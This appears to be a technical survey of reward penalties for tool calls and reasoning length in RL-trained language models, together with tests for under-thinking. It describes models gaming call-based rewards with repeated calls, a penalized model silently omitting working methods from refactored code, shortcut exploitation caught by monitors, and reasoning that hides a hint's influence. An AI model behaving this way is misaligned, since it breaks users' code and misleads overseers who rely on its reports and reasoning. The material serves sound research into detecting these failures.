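In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), Dariani, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions with tools. Each question comes with a reference list of tool calls, with 3.15 calls on average. One of their rewards gave credit for every reference call the model made and did not penalize other calls. After 100 training steps, the model made 18.33 calls per question, half of them repeats. It called 98% of the tools on the lists, but in 97% of episodes it reached the call limit without giving an answer.

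Dariani and colleagues fixed this by switching to a reward that also falls as the share of calls missing from the reference list rises, without adding a penalty for each call. The average dropped to about three calls, and every episode ended with an answer. Neither reward depended on that answer, so the experiment shows what happens when calls themselves earn reward.

Models also make more tool calls when the reward simply doesn't penalise them. *Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-4B a translation tool and rewarded only the quality of its answers. On maths problems in widely used languages, tool use rose from 0.7% to 87.7% (apparently a share of the two calls allowed per answer), while accuracy stayed at 64.3%. The model often translated its answer as well, even when the answer was a number.

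Wasted calls are common in longer tasks too. In *CARE-PO* (2026), Ye, Yao and colleagues examined 221 attempts by Qwen3.5 models of 9 and 27 billion parameters at questions from GAIA, which take many steps and several tools. A judge model classed 68% of the calls as removable. The result of each call stays in the agent's context, so a useless search adds to the text the agent has to process on every later turn.

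### How a lucky guess makes a tool look unnecessary

OTC, a method that Hongru Wang and colleagues published in 2025, gives correct answers more reward when they use fewer tool calls. It compares each correct rollout with the one that made the fewest calls on the same prompt. If one correct rollout makes two searches and another makes seven, the first earns more, and the designer doesn't have to know how many searches the question needs. But if a third rollout guesses the right answer without searching, the minimum falls to zero, and the method treats even two searches as excessive.

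Jayarao and colleagues compared OTC with three other ways of charging for translations. They trained Qwen3-4B on 22 languages, from English and Chinese to Wolof and Twi, with tasks that included maths and multiple-choice questions. A model with 122 billion parameters did the translating. The four charges were:

- **Flat penalty:** every call costs λ, whether or not the answer is right.
- **OTC:** as above.
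- **Group-relative charge:** among the correct rollouts for a prompt, those with fewer calls gain reward and those with more calls lose it. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano used the same idea for length.
- **Confidence gate:** the group-relative charge applies only if at least six of the eight rollouts are correct without a translation.

The table gives accuracy, with tool use in brackets. All the charges use λ = 0.1.

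| Reward | Questions, high-resource languages | Questions, low-resource languages | Maths, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 82.3% (0%) | 49.3% (1%) | 30.1% (7%) |
| Free translations | 82.3% (77%) | 76.0% (66%) | 62.8% (93%) |
| Flat penalty | 82.0% (0%) | 48.7% (1%) | 51.5% (28%) |
| OTC | 82.7% (0%) | 50.2% (2%) | 42.2% (23%) |
| Group-relative, no gate | 81.3% (0%) | 51.3% (2%) | 49.2% (27%) |
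| Group-relative, with gate | 80.7% (20%) | 74.5% (48%) | 61.2% (56%) |

In high-resource languages, the three ungated charges removed nearly every call with negligible loss of accuracy. The gate left about a quarter of the calls in place and scored slightly lower, so a developer who tested only those languages would reject it. On questions in low-resource languages, the same three charges removed almost all of the tool's benefit. That test has 600 questions, so a 24-point gap is far too large to be sampling error.

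Jayarao and colleagues blame a feedback loop. When the model guesses the right option on a question it can't read, the rollouts that translated the question lose reward. The model then translates less often and guesses more, so more groups of rollouts contain a lucky guess and the charge applies more often.

If this is right, the damage should be greatest where answers without the tool are most often correct. The results allow a rough check because the researchers also built two artificial languages by replacing every English word with nonsense syllables. The last four columns show how much of the accuracy gain from the free tool remained under each charge, as a share of that gain.

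| Task | Accuracy without the tool | Tool use before training | Flat | OTC | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, artificial languages | 6% | 43% | 75% | 50% | 71% | 93% |
| Maths, low-resource languages | 26% | 7% | 65% | 37% | 58% | 95% |
| Questions, low-resource languages | 44% | 1% | none | 3% | 7% | 94% |

The order fits the explanation, but it fits another equally well. The untrained model rarely used the tool on the tasks where the charges did the most harm, so early in training it had few chances to learn that translating helps.

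The size of the penalty can't account for the collapse, because the policy the model used when translations were free would have earned more reward than the one it learned under the flat penalty. With free translations, the model made about 1.3 calls per low-resource question and got 76% right. At 0.1 per call, that policy would earn about 0.63 on average, while the learned policy earned 0.48.

This also helps explain why changing λ did not help when the charges were ungated. Jayarao and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.3, and tool use settled at the same low level each time. They used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that in its standard form also divides by the group's standard deviation, so λ can cancel as it does with length penalties.

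### What the gate does

Suppose all eight rollouts for a question answer without translating. The next table shows how often they would include enough correct answers to trigger a charge. With no gate, one correct answer is enough. The middle and bottom rows assume that all questions are equally hard, but real questions vary in difficulty.

| Chance of success without the tool | At least one right | At least four right | At least six right |
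|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (a blind guess among four options) | 90% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 49% (untrained model, low-resource questions) | 99.5% | 61% | 13% |
| 82% (untrained model, high-resource questions) | nearly 100% | 99% | 84% |

A threshold of six separates the languages well without language labels. Four was too lenient in practice. At the same point in training, tool use on maths problems in low-resource languages was 38% with a threshold of four and 58% with six.

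The gated model kept most of its advantage on nine languages it had not trained on, answering 73.7% of low-resource questions correctly, compared with 44.7% under the flat penalty and 47.0% under OTC. In an 8-billion-parameter version, the gate preserved 94% of the free tool's gain on low-resource questions with about two thirds as many calls. Jayarao and colleagues raised the threshold to seven and cut λ to 0.01 for that run. They did not train the larger model with the ungated charges.

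### Paying a stronger model for help

A call to another model can cost almost nothing or more than all the agent's own thinking, so the agent has to decide how much help to request. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) first tests whether outside help does anything that more thinking can't. The researchers interrupted wrong attempts by Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models of up to 14 billion parameters and continued each one eight times from the same point. Where all eight continuations failed, a prompt to double-check helped only a little, while a relevant hint from a stronger model helped much more. With 64 continuations, 28 of 76 such points produced at least one success, but even at those points a hint was far more useful than a prompt to reconsider.

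They then trained FLyBy-4B, a version of Qwen3-4B that can put short questions to three DeepSeek models of increasing strength and price. The outside model doesn't see the original problem, and the software rejects questions that copy too much of it. The reward is

correct × (1 − λ × cost)

where cost runs from 0 for the cheapest rollout in a group of eight to 1 for the most expensive. It counts dollars, including the small model's own computing time, so a question that replaces a long derivation can lower the total.

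This multiplicative form limits the advantage of a lucky guess. A correct answer loses at most a fraction λ of its reward, so even the most heavily penalized approach gets a higher reward on average than the least penalized one if it succeeds often enough. In relative terms, it must succeed about 5% more often at λ = 0.05, 11% more often at λ = 0.1, and 25% more often at λ = 0.2.

Lee and colleagues compared these three values of λ. The model learned to ask several questions per problem in every run, although its earlier supervised training had included only single questions. The value of λ affected which questions it asked. At 0.05 it moved gradually towards the stronger, more expensive models, while at 0.1 and 0.2 it mostly stayed with the cheapest. At 0.2, some correct but expensive rollouts got negative advantages, so training discouraged them. This effect was negligible at the lower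 values.

This fits the limit of 1/7, or about 0.14, derived earlier for a group of eight with one failure. At λ = 0.1, a correct rollout can get a negative advantage only if all eight are correct. Because Lee and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, that advantage can't fall below −0.1.

The main model uses λ = 0.1. On 1,158 problems that Qwen3-4B usually fails, these were the results:

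| Model | One attempt correct | At least one of eight correct | Cost of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8% | 21.2% | 1.1 cents |
| FLyBy-4B before RL | 11.0% | 36.4% | 0.7 cents |
| FLyBy-4B | 16.9% | 46.0% | 0.7 cents |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 41.6% | 2.0 cents |

RL with a cost term clearly didn't stop the model from seeking help. It is harder to say whether the term held the model back, because Lee and colleagues compared only the model's behaviour across the three values of λ, not its accuracy, and did not train a version with λ = 0.

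### Telling a redundant call from a necessary one

A research agent may make dozens of calls on one question, and a designer wants to remove the useless ones without touching the rest. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, let successful rollouts set the standard. If one rollout finds the answer with five calls, they treat the extra calls in a rollout that needed ten as redundant. Their reward multiplies correctness by a factor for calls and a similar one for tokens. With m for the smallest number of calls in a correct rollout, the factor for calls is

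2e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = (calls − m) / m

It equals 1 for the rollout with the fewest calls and 0.54 for one with twice as many. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without these factors. Across four benchmarks, the factors cut calls by 21–37%. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on GAIA and fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points on the other three. When they removed correctness from the reward, so that a quick failure could earn the full reward, the agent almost stopped searching. It averaged 0.07 calls per GAIA question and got 13.6% right.

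The correctness factor does not protect against correct guesses. If a correct guess makes m zero, the formula divides by a tiny constant instead, so d becomes very large and every correct rollout that used a tool scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. This may rarely happen with open-ended research questions, which are hard to guess, but it would happen constantly with the multiple-choice questions in *Translate-R1*.

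Ye and colleagues set the standard before training begins. For each task, a judge model takes a successful attempt from an existing dataset and reduces it to the essential steps. The number of steps becomes the task's budget, and the facts those steps uncover become a checklist of evidence. The cost of a rollout is then

u = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + share of the evidence not found

so a repeated call counts twice. A correct rollout earns 1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u)), where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the reward between 0.5 and 1.5. A wrong one can earn up to nearly 0.5 for the evidence it found. The steepness γ depends on a low-effort or high-effort tag in the prompt, so one trained model offers the user two settings.

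The table uses an example task with a budget of three calls and γ = 1. All the rollouts are correct, and the SlimSearcher columns leave out its token factor.

| Rollout | SlimSearcher, no guess in the group | SlimSearcher, with the guess | CARE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess, no calls | – | 1 | 1 |
| Three calls, all the evidence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Six different calls, all the evidence | 0.54 | 0 | 0.62 |

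Under CARE-PO, the guess earns no more reward than a careful answer that stays within the budget, because the penalty for missing evidence equals the penalty for three calls. However, a careful answer that needs four calls earns 0.84, less than the guess.

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes and ran their own implementation of OTC for comparison. These are the GAIA results:

| Model | Untrained: accuracy, calls | OTC: accuracy, calls | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
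|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.3 | 28.1%, 4.1 | 31.9%, 5.0 | 31.9%, 7.6 |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.3 | 40.6%, 5.0 | 39.8%, 3.4 | 43.8%, 4.4 |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.7 | 52.1%, 5.6 | 57.4%, 5.2 | 54.7%, 6.1 |

The OTC figures for the largest model come from an early checkpoint. After step 300 of that run, the agent's calls fell to 0.01 per rollout. CARE-PO never collapsed, but the fixed budget may not be the only reason, because Ye and colleagues also added a stored successful attempt to every group. They did not train a model on correctness alone, so the gains over the untrained models could come from RL itself.

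CARE-PO did remove some useful calls. According to the judge model, 58% of the calls that the 9-billion-parameter model dropped at low effort were repeats, 20% had returned nothing new, and 21% were necessary, or about one necessary call dropped per question. GAIA accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the trained model also got stuck in loops less often. The untrained model used all 20 allowed calls in 15.6% of attempts, and almost all of those attempts failed. The trained model reached the limit in 1.4% of attempts.

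The same model lost accuracy on questions with less waste to remove. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where a typical question needs two facts, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort. It also fell on three similar benchmarks. The 4- and 27-billion-parameter models had no significant losses on these tests.

Neither paper tests the other's method. SlimSearcher is far easier to apply because it needs only an answer key, and it suits questions whose answers can't be guessed. CARE-PO requires a successful attempt and a judge's analysis for every training task, but its standard doesn't tighten as the agent's own rollouts get shorter.

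### What to count, what to compare it with, and when to start

The number of calls is a poor measure of cost when prices differ. At Lee and colleagues' prices, the longest reply from the strongest DeepSeek model costs about 55 times as much as the longest reply from the cheapest. That is also the cost of 7,000 tokens of the small model's own reasoning. SlimSearcher's experiments give every tool the same weight. Penalizing only calls can also encourage the agent to replace a cheap search with pages of recollection, so the penalty should include the agent's own tokens, as FLyBy's does.

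A fixed penalty per call can be calculated without looking at other rollouts, but it discourages necessary and unnecessary calls equally. Measuring each rollout against the correct one with the lowest penalty works well if guesses almost never succeed, but it is dangerous on multiple-choice or yes-or-no tasks, where a lucky guess can set the standard. A fixed budget avoids this problem if the reward also checks that the agent found the evidence. Whatever the standard, the designer should cap the share of a correct answer's reward that the penalty can remove, so that a lucky guess can't make a careful answer worthless.

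The confidence gate opens only after the model has shown it can manage without the tool, which it can show only in rollouts that skip the tool. Qwen3-4B produced many such rollouts because it hardly used the translator before training. If a model already used the translator in 90% of rollouts, at least six of eight rollouts would skip it in only about one group in 43,000, however well the model knew the language. The gate would almost never open, and the model would keep making unnecessary translator calls.

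Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, deal with this by barring tools in at least two of every 16 rollouts. Their penalty for tool calls grows with the share of rollouts that succeed, so it stays small on hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 2.08 tool calls on questions that require outside knowledge, compared with 2.87 under plain GRPO. Its average F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, was 51.6, compared with 46.8 under plain GRPO. The method also changes how much each token counts in training, which may account for part of the gain.

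Two tool-free rollouts are too few to tell whether the model knows the answer or guessed it, though. On a four-option question, at least one of two blind guesses is right 44% of the time. A designer could run the model without tools several times on every training question, penalize tool calls only on the questions it nearly always gets right, and repeat the measurement during training. This takes extra rollouts, and none of these papers tests it, but it would work whether the model starts out calling tools too often or too rarely.

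## Testing whether the trained model thinks too little

A model that has learned to skip work can still earn a high reward in training, so the designer has to check for under-thinking with tests not used in the reward. Six tests are useful, and it makes sense to run them in this order.

| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Train a second model in the same way with λ = 0 | Whether the penalty caused a change, or RL itself did | Skipped work that the tests don't score |
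| Report accuracy separately for each level of difficulty | Losses that an average hides | The reason for the loss |
| Repeat the tests at several token caps | Whether the ranking of the two models depends on the cap | Whether the model could use more tokens than it does |
| Report pass@k beside average accuracy | Whether the model can still solve as many different problems | Lucky guesses, which raise pass@k |
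| Make the model continue after it stops | Whether it stopped too early or lost the ability | A bad method chosen at the start |
| Use tasks unlike the training set | Whether the habit of brevity does harm elsewhere | Any kind of task the designer didn't include |

### The same training without the penalty

Earlier sections used a run with λ = 0 to measure lost accuracy, and such a run is just as useful for measuring side effects. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) studied *abstention*, which means declining to answer a question that has no definite answer. Many of their questions were grade-school maths problems with one necessary number removed. They trained three models of about 4 billion parameters and one of 8 billion on a mixture of questions, about 60% of them unanswerable, and compared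 three rewards.

The first reward counted only whether the model answered or abstained correctly. The second also subtracted 0.0001 for every token beyond the first 200 (512 for the largest model). That is 0.1 per thousand tokens, and it applied to wrong answers too. The third, called SURE, was

0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the position of the first one that notes missing information. A judge model finds that sentence. If there isn't one, the last term is zero, so SURE puts little pressure on length when a question is complete.

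| Reward | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Average reasoning on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 1,055 tokens |
| Accuracy only | −0.02 | 1,068 tokens |
| SURE | −0.03 | 689 tokens |
| Accuracy with length penalty | −0.09 | 275 tokens |

Abstention improved under all three rewards. Without the accuracy-only run, a developer might have credited the length penalty with that improvement. The same run shows that the penalty accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.09 lost on answerable questions.

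The loss could mean that the models reasoned worse, or that they declined questions they could have answered, since a refusal is short and counts as wrong there. Separate results on grade-school problems suggest that the explanation varies by model. Each cell gives the model's accuracy on answerable problems, then the share of unanswerable problems on which it abstained.

| Model | Accuracy only | With length penalty | SURE |
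|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 75.2%, 69.1% | 72.5%, 71.1% | 72.9%, 79.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 73.8%, 71.8% | 73.0%, 66.0% | 71.8%, 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.8%, 72.8% | 62.8%, 87.2% | 76.2%, 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 78.6%, 69.8% | 68.2%, 69.2% | 70.6%, 63.0% |

With the penalty, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on answerable problems fell 14 points and its abstention rate on unanswerable ones rose 14 points, as expected if it had learned to decline more often in general. The Llama model lost 10 points of accuracy without abstaining more, so its reasoning probably got worse.

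SURE's accuracy advantage on this test also comes almost entirely from Qwen3-4B. Because SURE left the models with two and a half times as much reasoning on answerable questions, the comparison doesn't show that it would beat a milder length penalty that left the same amount of reasoning.

### Easy and hard tasks apart

OptimalThinkingBench, from Aggarwal and colleagues, tests models on both easy and hard problems. Its simple half has 1,327 general questions from 72 subjects and 133 of the easiest problems in the MATH collection. The model Llama-4-Maverick wrote the general questions and their reference answers, then answered each question eight times. The researchers kept a question only if all eight answers agreed with the reference.

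For the hard half, they began with 100 kinds of puzzle and four maths benchmarks, and kept those on which Qwen3-1.7B with thinking beat Qwen3-235B-A22B without thinking by more than ten points. That left eleven kinds of puzzle and two maths competition benchmarks, with 610 questions in total. This is a good filter because thinking demonstrably helps on every kind of task that remains. If a trained model loses accuracy on these tasks, it is hard to argue that it only gave up on problems it couldn't have solved anyway.

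The benchmark combines the two halves into one score. On the simple half, a correct answer that used T reasoning tokens scores roughly 1 − T/1,000, or zero if T is 1,000 or more. This is a multiplicative penalty with a rate of 1 per thousand tokens, ten times the rate in many of the worked examples above. The hard half is scored by plain accuracy. The combined score is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the score on the simple half and b the score on the hard half, and it stays close to the lower of the two.

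Aggarwal and colleagues tested several published models whose training encouraged brevity. Two of the researchers had developed L1, one of the training methods. One model, SB-DS, appears to come from ShorterBetter, another method with a length reward.

| Model | Simple questions: accuracy, tokens | Hard tasks: accuracy, tokens | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.5%, 1,172 | 23.6%, 11,763 | 24.5 |
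| with L1 | 91.1%, 1,037 | 21.8%, 2,853 | 20.8 |
| with SB-DS | 82.2%, 110 | 14.5%, 3,155 | 24.3 |
| with AdaptThink | 90.8%, 211 | 25.4%, 10,224 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.1%, 1,588 | 47.7%, 13,858 | 24.3 |
| with L1 | 97.5%, 867 | 34.6%, 4,867 | 28.5 |

The combined score is a poor guide to under-thinking. SB-DS lost nine points on the simple questions and more than a third of its successes on the hard tasks, yet its combined score hardly moved. Qwen3-8B with L1 lost over a quarter of its successes on the hard tasks, and its score went up. A developer looking for damage should read the two accuracy columns and ignore the combined score. (L1 models follow a length given in the prompt, so their results may also depend on the length requested.)

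AdaptThink is the exception: it uses far fewer tokens on simple questions and is slightly more accurate on hard ones. This agrees with Shim and colleagues' tests, in which AdaptThink hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model on hard problems but helped a 7-billion-parameter one. None of the comparisons in the table includes a model trained with the same RL but no penalty, so the penalties may do more harm than the table shows.

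The benchmark has few questions of medium difficulty, where He and colleagues found that accuracy depends most on length. The filter for simple questions also removes any where a quick answer is sometimes wrong, which are the ones where a short check would be worthwhile. A developer should add questions that the λ = 0 model solves between a quarter and three quarters of the time.

In the October 2025 version of the results, OpenAI's o3 had the highest combined score, 71.1, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 68.3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking on at 64.2. GPT-OSS-20B scored 57.3, and every other open-weight model scored below 50. These scores predate the current frontier models, but the benchmark can generate new questions of the same kinds. *Think Right* uses the same combined score to evaluate its training method.

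### More tokens and more attempts

As Wu and colleagues' tests showed, a single token cap can rank two models in the wrong order, so the designer should draw the whole curve of accuracy against the cap for both the penalized model and its λ = 0 twin. The highest cap isn't always the twin's best. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured a 32-billion-parameter R1 model on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA:

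| Token budget | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.4% | 48.2% | 52.5% | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.9% | 53.1% |

Suppose a penalized version of this model scored 54.5%. Compared with the original at 16,000 tokens, it would seem to have gained 1.4 points. Compared with the original at 10,000 tokens, it would have lost 1.1. The second comparison is the right one for a user who can set the budget. (Differences this small would need repeated runs to confirm.)

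If accuracy falls under a tight token cap, the only reason may be that the cap cut off the model's output. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2026) reports accuracy drops of up to 36% on basic maths under token limits. In the same study, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models did not improve when the effort setting was raised from low to high.

The amount of reasoning that looks redundant is also a poor guide to how much a model can safely lose. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) stopped six models at successive points in their reasoning and asked for an answer each time. On MATH500, its redundancy measure averaged 78.8%, and final accuracy was 1.8 points below the peak. On GPQA Diamond, redundancy was 61.4%, but final accuracy was 17 points below the peak. If a model learned to stop near the peak and not well before it, cutting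 the extra reasoning would barely change accuracy on MATH500 and could raise it considerably on GPQA Diamond.

Average accuracy can also stay level while the range of problems a model can solve shrinks. Take two models that each average 50% on 100 problems. One solves every problem half the time, so at least one of eight attempts succeeds on 99.6% of them. The other always solves the same 50 problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@8 is 50%. With n attempts at a problem, of which c are correct, the standard estimate is

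pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

If a penalized model has the same average as its unpenalized twin but a lower pass@k, it probably no longer runs some of the long searches that occasionally solved hard problems. If the average is lower and pass@k is the same, the model can still find the answers but does so less reliably. A higher average with the same pass@k may mean that the model has stopped abandoning correct answers after reaching them. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) finds that the right answer often appears partway through the reasoning but isn't always there at the end.

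Pass@k is worthless on multiple-choice questions, because eight blind guesses among four options will usually include a correct one.

### Making the model continue

If a penalized model does worse than its unpenalized twin, the designer needs to know whether it stops reasoning too soon or has lost the ability to do the task. The designer can test this by asking for longer reasoning in the prompt, or by replacing the token that ends the reasoning with a word such as "wait", which makes the model continue.

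An otherwise identical model trained without the penalty (λ = 0) should also be forced to keep thinking, since extra thinking may help any model. Suppose forcing raises this model's score from 80% to 81% and the penalized model's score from 70% to 78%. The gap shrinks from ten points to three, so early stopping accounts for about seven points of the original gap. The other three could come from lost ability, or from mistakes near the beginning that extra thinking at the end doesn't repair.

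If the model has only learned to stop early, a different prompt or a short period of further training may be enough to fix it. If it has lost the ability to use a method, the developer probably has to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

Tsvilodub and colleagues ran part of this test. They told their 4-billion-parameter models that the task was very important and asked for detailed reasoning. On answerable questions, the untrained models added 160 tokens, the accuracy-only models 158, the SURE models 134 and the length-penalized models 91. They conclude that the length penalty made reasoning less flexible.

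The untrained models added more tokens in response to the request (160, compared with 91 for the length-penalized models), but the penalized models' increase was larger relative to their starting length. They started from about 275 tokens, so they grew by about a third, while the untrained models grew by about 15%. These percentages are rough because the starting lengths also include the 8-billion-parameter model. Neither comparison is enough on its own, because the test is meant to show whether accuracy recovers.

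Another warning sign is that the model writes about the same amount whatever the question, which means it isn't matching its effort to the task. With the plain penalty, reasoning on unanswerable questions fell into a narrow range of lengths, whereas SURE preserved more of the original variety.

### Tasks unlike the training set

Training a model to give shorter answers in maths doesn't always make it less accurate on other tasks. Hu and colleagues tested their 1.5-billion-parameter SmartThinker model on general knowledge, applied maths and two sets of programming problems. Its answers were on average 36% shorter than the starting model's, and its accuracy was 0.5 to 1.2 points higher on each of the four tests. As in their main results, they didn't compare it with a model trained by RL on correctness alone.

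How far the habit carries over to other tasks is hard to predict. Aggarwal and colleagues found that AdaptThink cut reasoning by 82% on maths but by only 37% on other subjects. They also found that the length of reasoning often depends on superficial features of the question. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the reasoning by about 42 tokens, and questions with numerical answers led to more reasoning even when the answer was a simple fact. A model that relies on such features may reason only briefly about a hard task that looks easy.

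Standard benchmarks, like the training reward, usually check only one final answer. A length penalty first removes work that earns no reward, so the designer needs some tasks where the work itself counts, such as copying a document without omissions or examining every item in a long list.

### A spelling check after maths training

Two researchers looked for side effects of this kind in a two-week project in February and March 2026. They mainly trained Qwen3-4B on 2,400 maths problems, using Arora and Zanette's reward, which penalizes length only in correct answers. They didn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so λ kept its intended meaning. In their most compressed runs, answers shrank to about 15% of their original length.

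Accuracy on the 2025 AIME seemed to hold throughout, but each checkpoint attempted each of the test's 30 problems only once. With accuracy near 65%, the standard error of each score is about nine percentage points, and that of the difference between two models is about twelve. The check could therefore easily miss a ten-point loss, though it would catch a collapse.

They then gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens containing one misspelled word, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors the text had. The original Qwen3-4B went through the text word by word and was right in 94 of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with λ = 0.4, the model was right in 84. In eight of its 16 failures, it went through the text a paragraph at a time and reported no errors. The other eight failures are close in number to the original model's six, so the change of method seems to explain most of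 the drop.

When the researchers prompted the trained model to think step by step, it went back to checking word by word, so it still had the ability but no longer used it by default. It also chose its method at the start of its reasoning, so training had changed how it approached the task as well as when it stopped. Adding "wait" at the end might not have helped, because the model could have gone over the same paragraphs again.

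A hundred attempts per model is a small sample for a difference of ten points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.94 × 0.06/100 + 0.84 × 0.16/100) = 0.044

so the drop is 2.3 standard errors, and a 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 1 to 19 points. If the two models were really equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts).

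That is fairly good evidence of a drop on this one text. All 200 attempts used the same text, so they don't show how much the drop would vary across texts. The researchers also picked two tasks to examine closely. If someone tries ten tasks that training hasn't affected, the chance that at least one shows a gap this convincing is about one in three. And they compared the penalized model with the original one, so the figures don't rule out that maths training without a penalty would have had the same effect. The visible change of method makes chance a less likely explanation than it would be based on the 4% alone, but the results still lack a comparison with a model trained without the penalty.

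The table gives the number of attempts per model needed for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 94%, at the usual 5% significance level.

| True drop | Attempts per model |
|---|---|
| 13 points | 100 |
| 10 points | 150 |
| 5 points | 480 |
| 2 points | 2,550 |

A developer who will accept a loss of at most 2% therefore needs thousands of attempts, preferably spread over many tasks. Testing both models on the same tasks and comparing them task by task reduces that number somewhat.

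### Code that goes missing

The second close examination used a refactoring benchmark. The model receives a class (a bundle of related functions, called methods) and must turn one method into a standalone function and return the complete, working code. The researchers ran 50 attempts per task. They compared the original model, a model after 100 RL steps without a penalty, and one after 100 steps at λ = 0.4 followed by 60 at λ = 0.6.

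The penalized model's success rate fell sharply on two of the tasks. It usually wrote the new function correctly, then copied out the class up to where the old method had been. It often stopped there, leaving out all the later methods, none of which needed changes. When the researchers reordered the methods so that a later one did need editing, the model included it and performance recovered fully.

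They regard this as a mild form of laziness, since the model still made every important change. A user who had asked for complete code might judge it more harshly, because pasting the result over the old file would delete working methods, and the program would fail wherever something called them.

The reward probably explains this. It penalised tokens in the final answer as well as in the reasoning, and maths answers are short, so training never included a task that needed a long answer. Copying unchanged code takes many tokens but almost no thought. Penalising only the reasoning tokens would remove the direct incentive to shorten the final answer, though nobody in this project tested that.

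A judge model that read the reasoning couldn't detect the omissions in advance, because the reasoning didn't mention them. For code, simply comparing the methods before and after would have found every omission. Where possible, such a check takes less compute and is more reliable than reading the reasoning.

Where it isn't, signals from inside the model may help. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to exploit hidden hints or a faulty checker, and also gave them open hints. To measure how early a model commits to an answer, they looked at the probabilities it would assign to possible answers if it had to answer at once, at each step of its reasoning. These probabilities tended to concentrate on a few answers early when the model relied on a shortcut, while in honest derivations they narrowed gradually. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the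 method had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.90 on maths problems with hidden hints, compared with 0.62 for a monitor that read the reasoning. On code with openly stated hints, it was hardly better, at 0.633 against 0.627.

None of those shortcuts came from a length penalty. A model that has rightly learned to answer easy questions quickly would also be expected to commit early on them, so a developer would have to compare the penalized model with its unpenalized twin on equally difficult questions. The method tests for early commitment to an answer, so it might not reveal that the model was about to leave code out.

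The two-week project found little effect in ordinary chat. A judge compared answers to 100 real user requests from Qwen3-4B models trained for 100 steps with and without the penalty. The two sets of answers were almost the same for confident errors, confusion, tone and amount of information. The model trained without the penalty was the right control, but a sample of 100 requests has a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects one request in a hundred. The researchers also tested three models on 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. After training with the penalty, all three gave more curt refusals and fewer explained ones, while their willingness to comply changed little.

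### Does the reasoning still admit what drove the answer?

A developer who reads a model's reasoning to find shortcuts relies on that reasoning being *faithful*, meaning that it includes what led the model to its answer. To test this, researchers usually give the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions that influence.

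Arora and Zanette reported that faithfulness fell as their length penalty grew. The two-week project found the opposite in Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model and Arora and Zanette's own 7-billion-parameter models. Across checkpoints, faithfulness rose roughly in line with how far training had shortened answers to maths problems.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of faithfulness. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention of the hint counted as faithful. The later researchers had a judge model decide whether the reasoning used the hint as a reason for the answer. Suppose a model writes that the professor prefers B but that it must work the problem out for itself, and then answers B. The first definition counts this as faithful and the second as unfaithful. A length penalty might well remove such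 passing remarks, which would lower the first measure without lowering the second.

When the later researchers used the first definition on Arora and Zanette's models, they matched the original results within the margin of error on all but one checkpoint. They had to experiment with the hint's position to do so. Placing it at the start, middle or end of the prompt gave quite different rates. Their own tests mostly put it in the middle, where it changed the model's answer most often.

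Faithfulness might increase only because shorter answers were already more faithful and training made them more common. The researchers tested this by combining the original model's faithfulness at each length with the trained model's distribution of lengths. In the most heavily penalized model, the change in length did not account for about 59% of the increase in faithfulness, and they found no convincing explanation for that remainder. They also showed models their own reasoning and asked whether the hint had mattered, wording the question so that "yes" was the admission in one version and "no" in the other. When the reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalized model was more likely to admit using it. The difference remained when the penalized model answered questions about the original model's reasoning.

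Both definitions measure a share of the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and training may change the number of those cases. Suppose the original model follows the hint on 100 questions and admits it on 30, while the trained model follows it on 200 and admits it on 80. Faithfulness has risen from 30% to 40%, but the number of questions on which the model follows the hint without admitting it has risen from 70 to 120. A developer who wants to know how often this happens should report that number across all questions, as well as the share.

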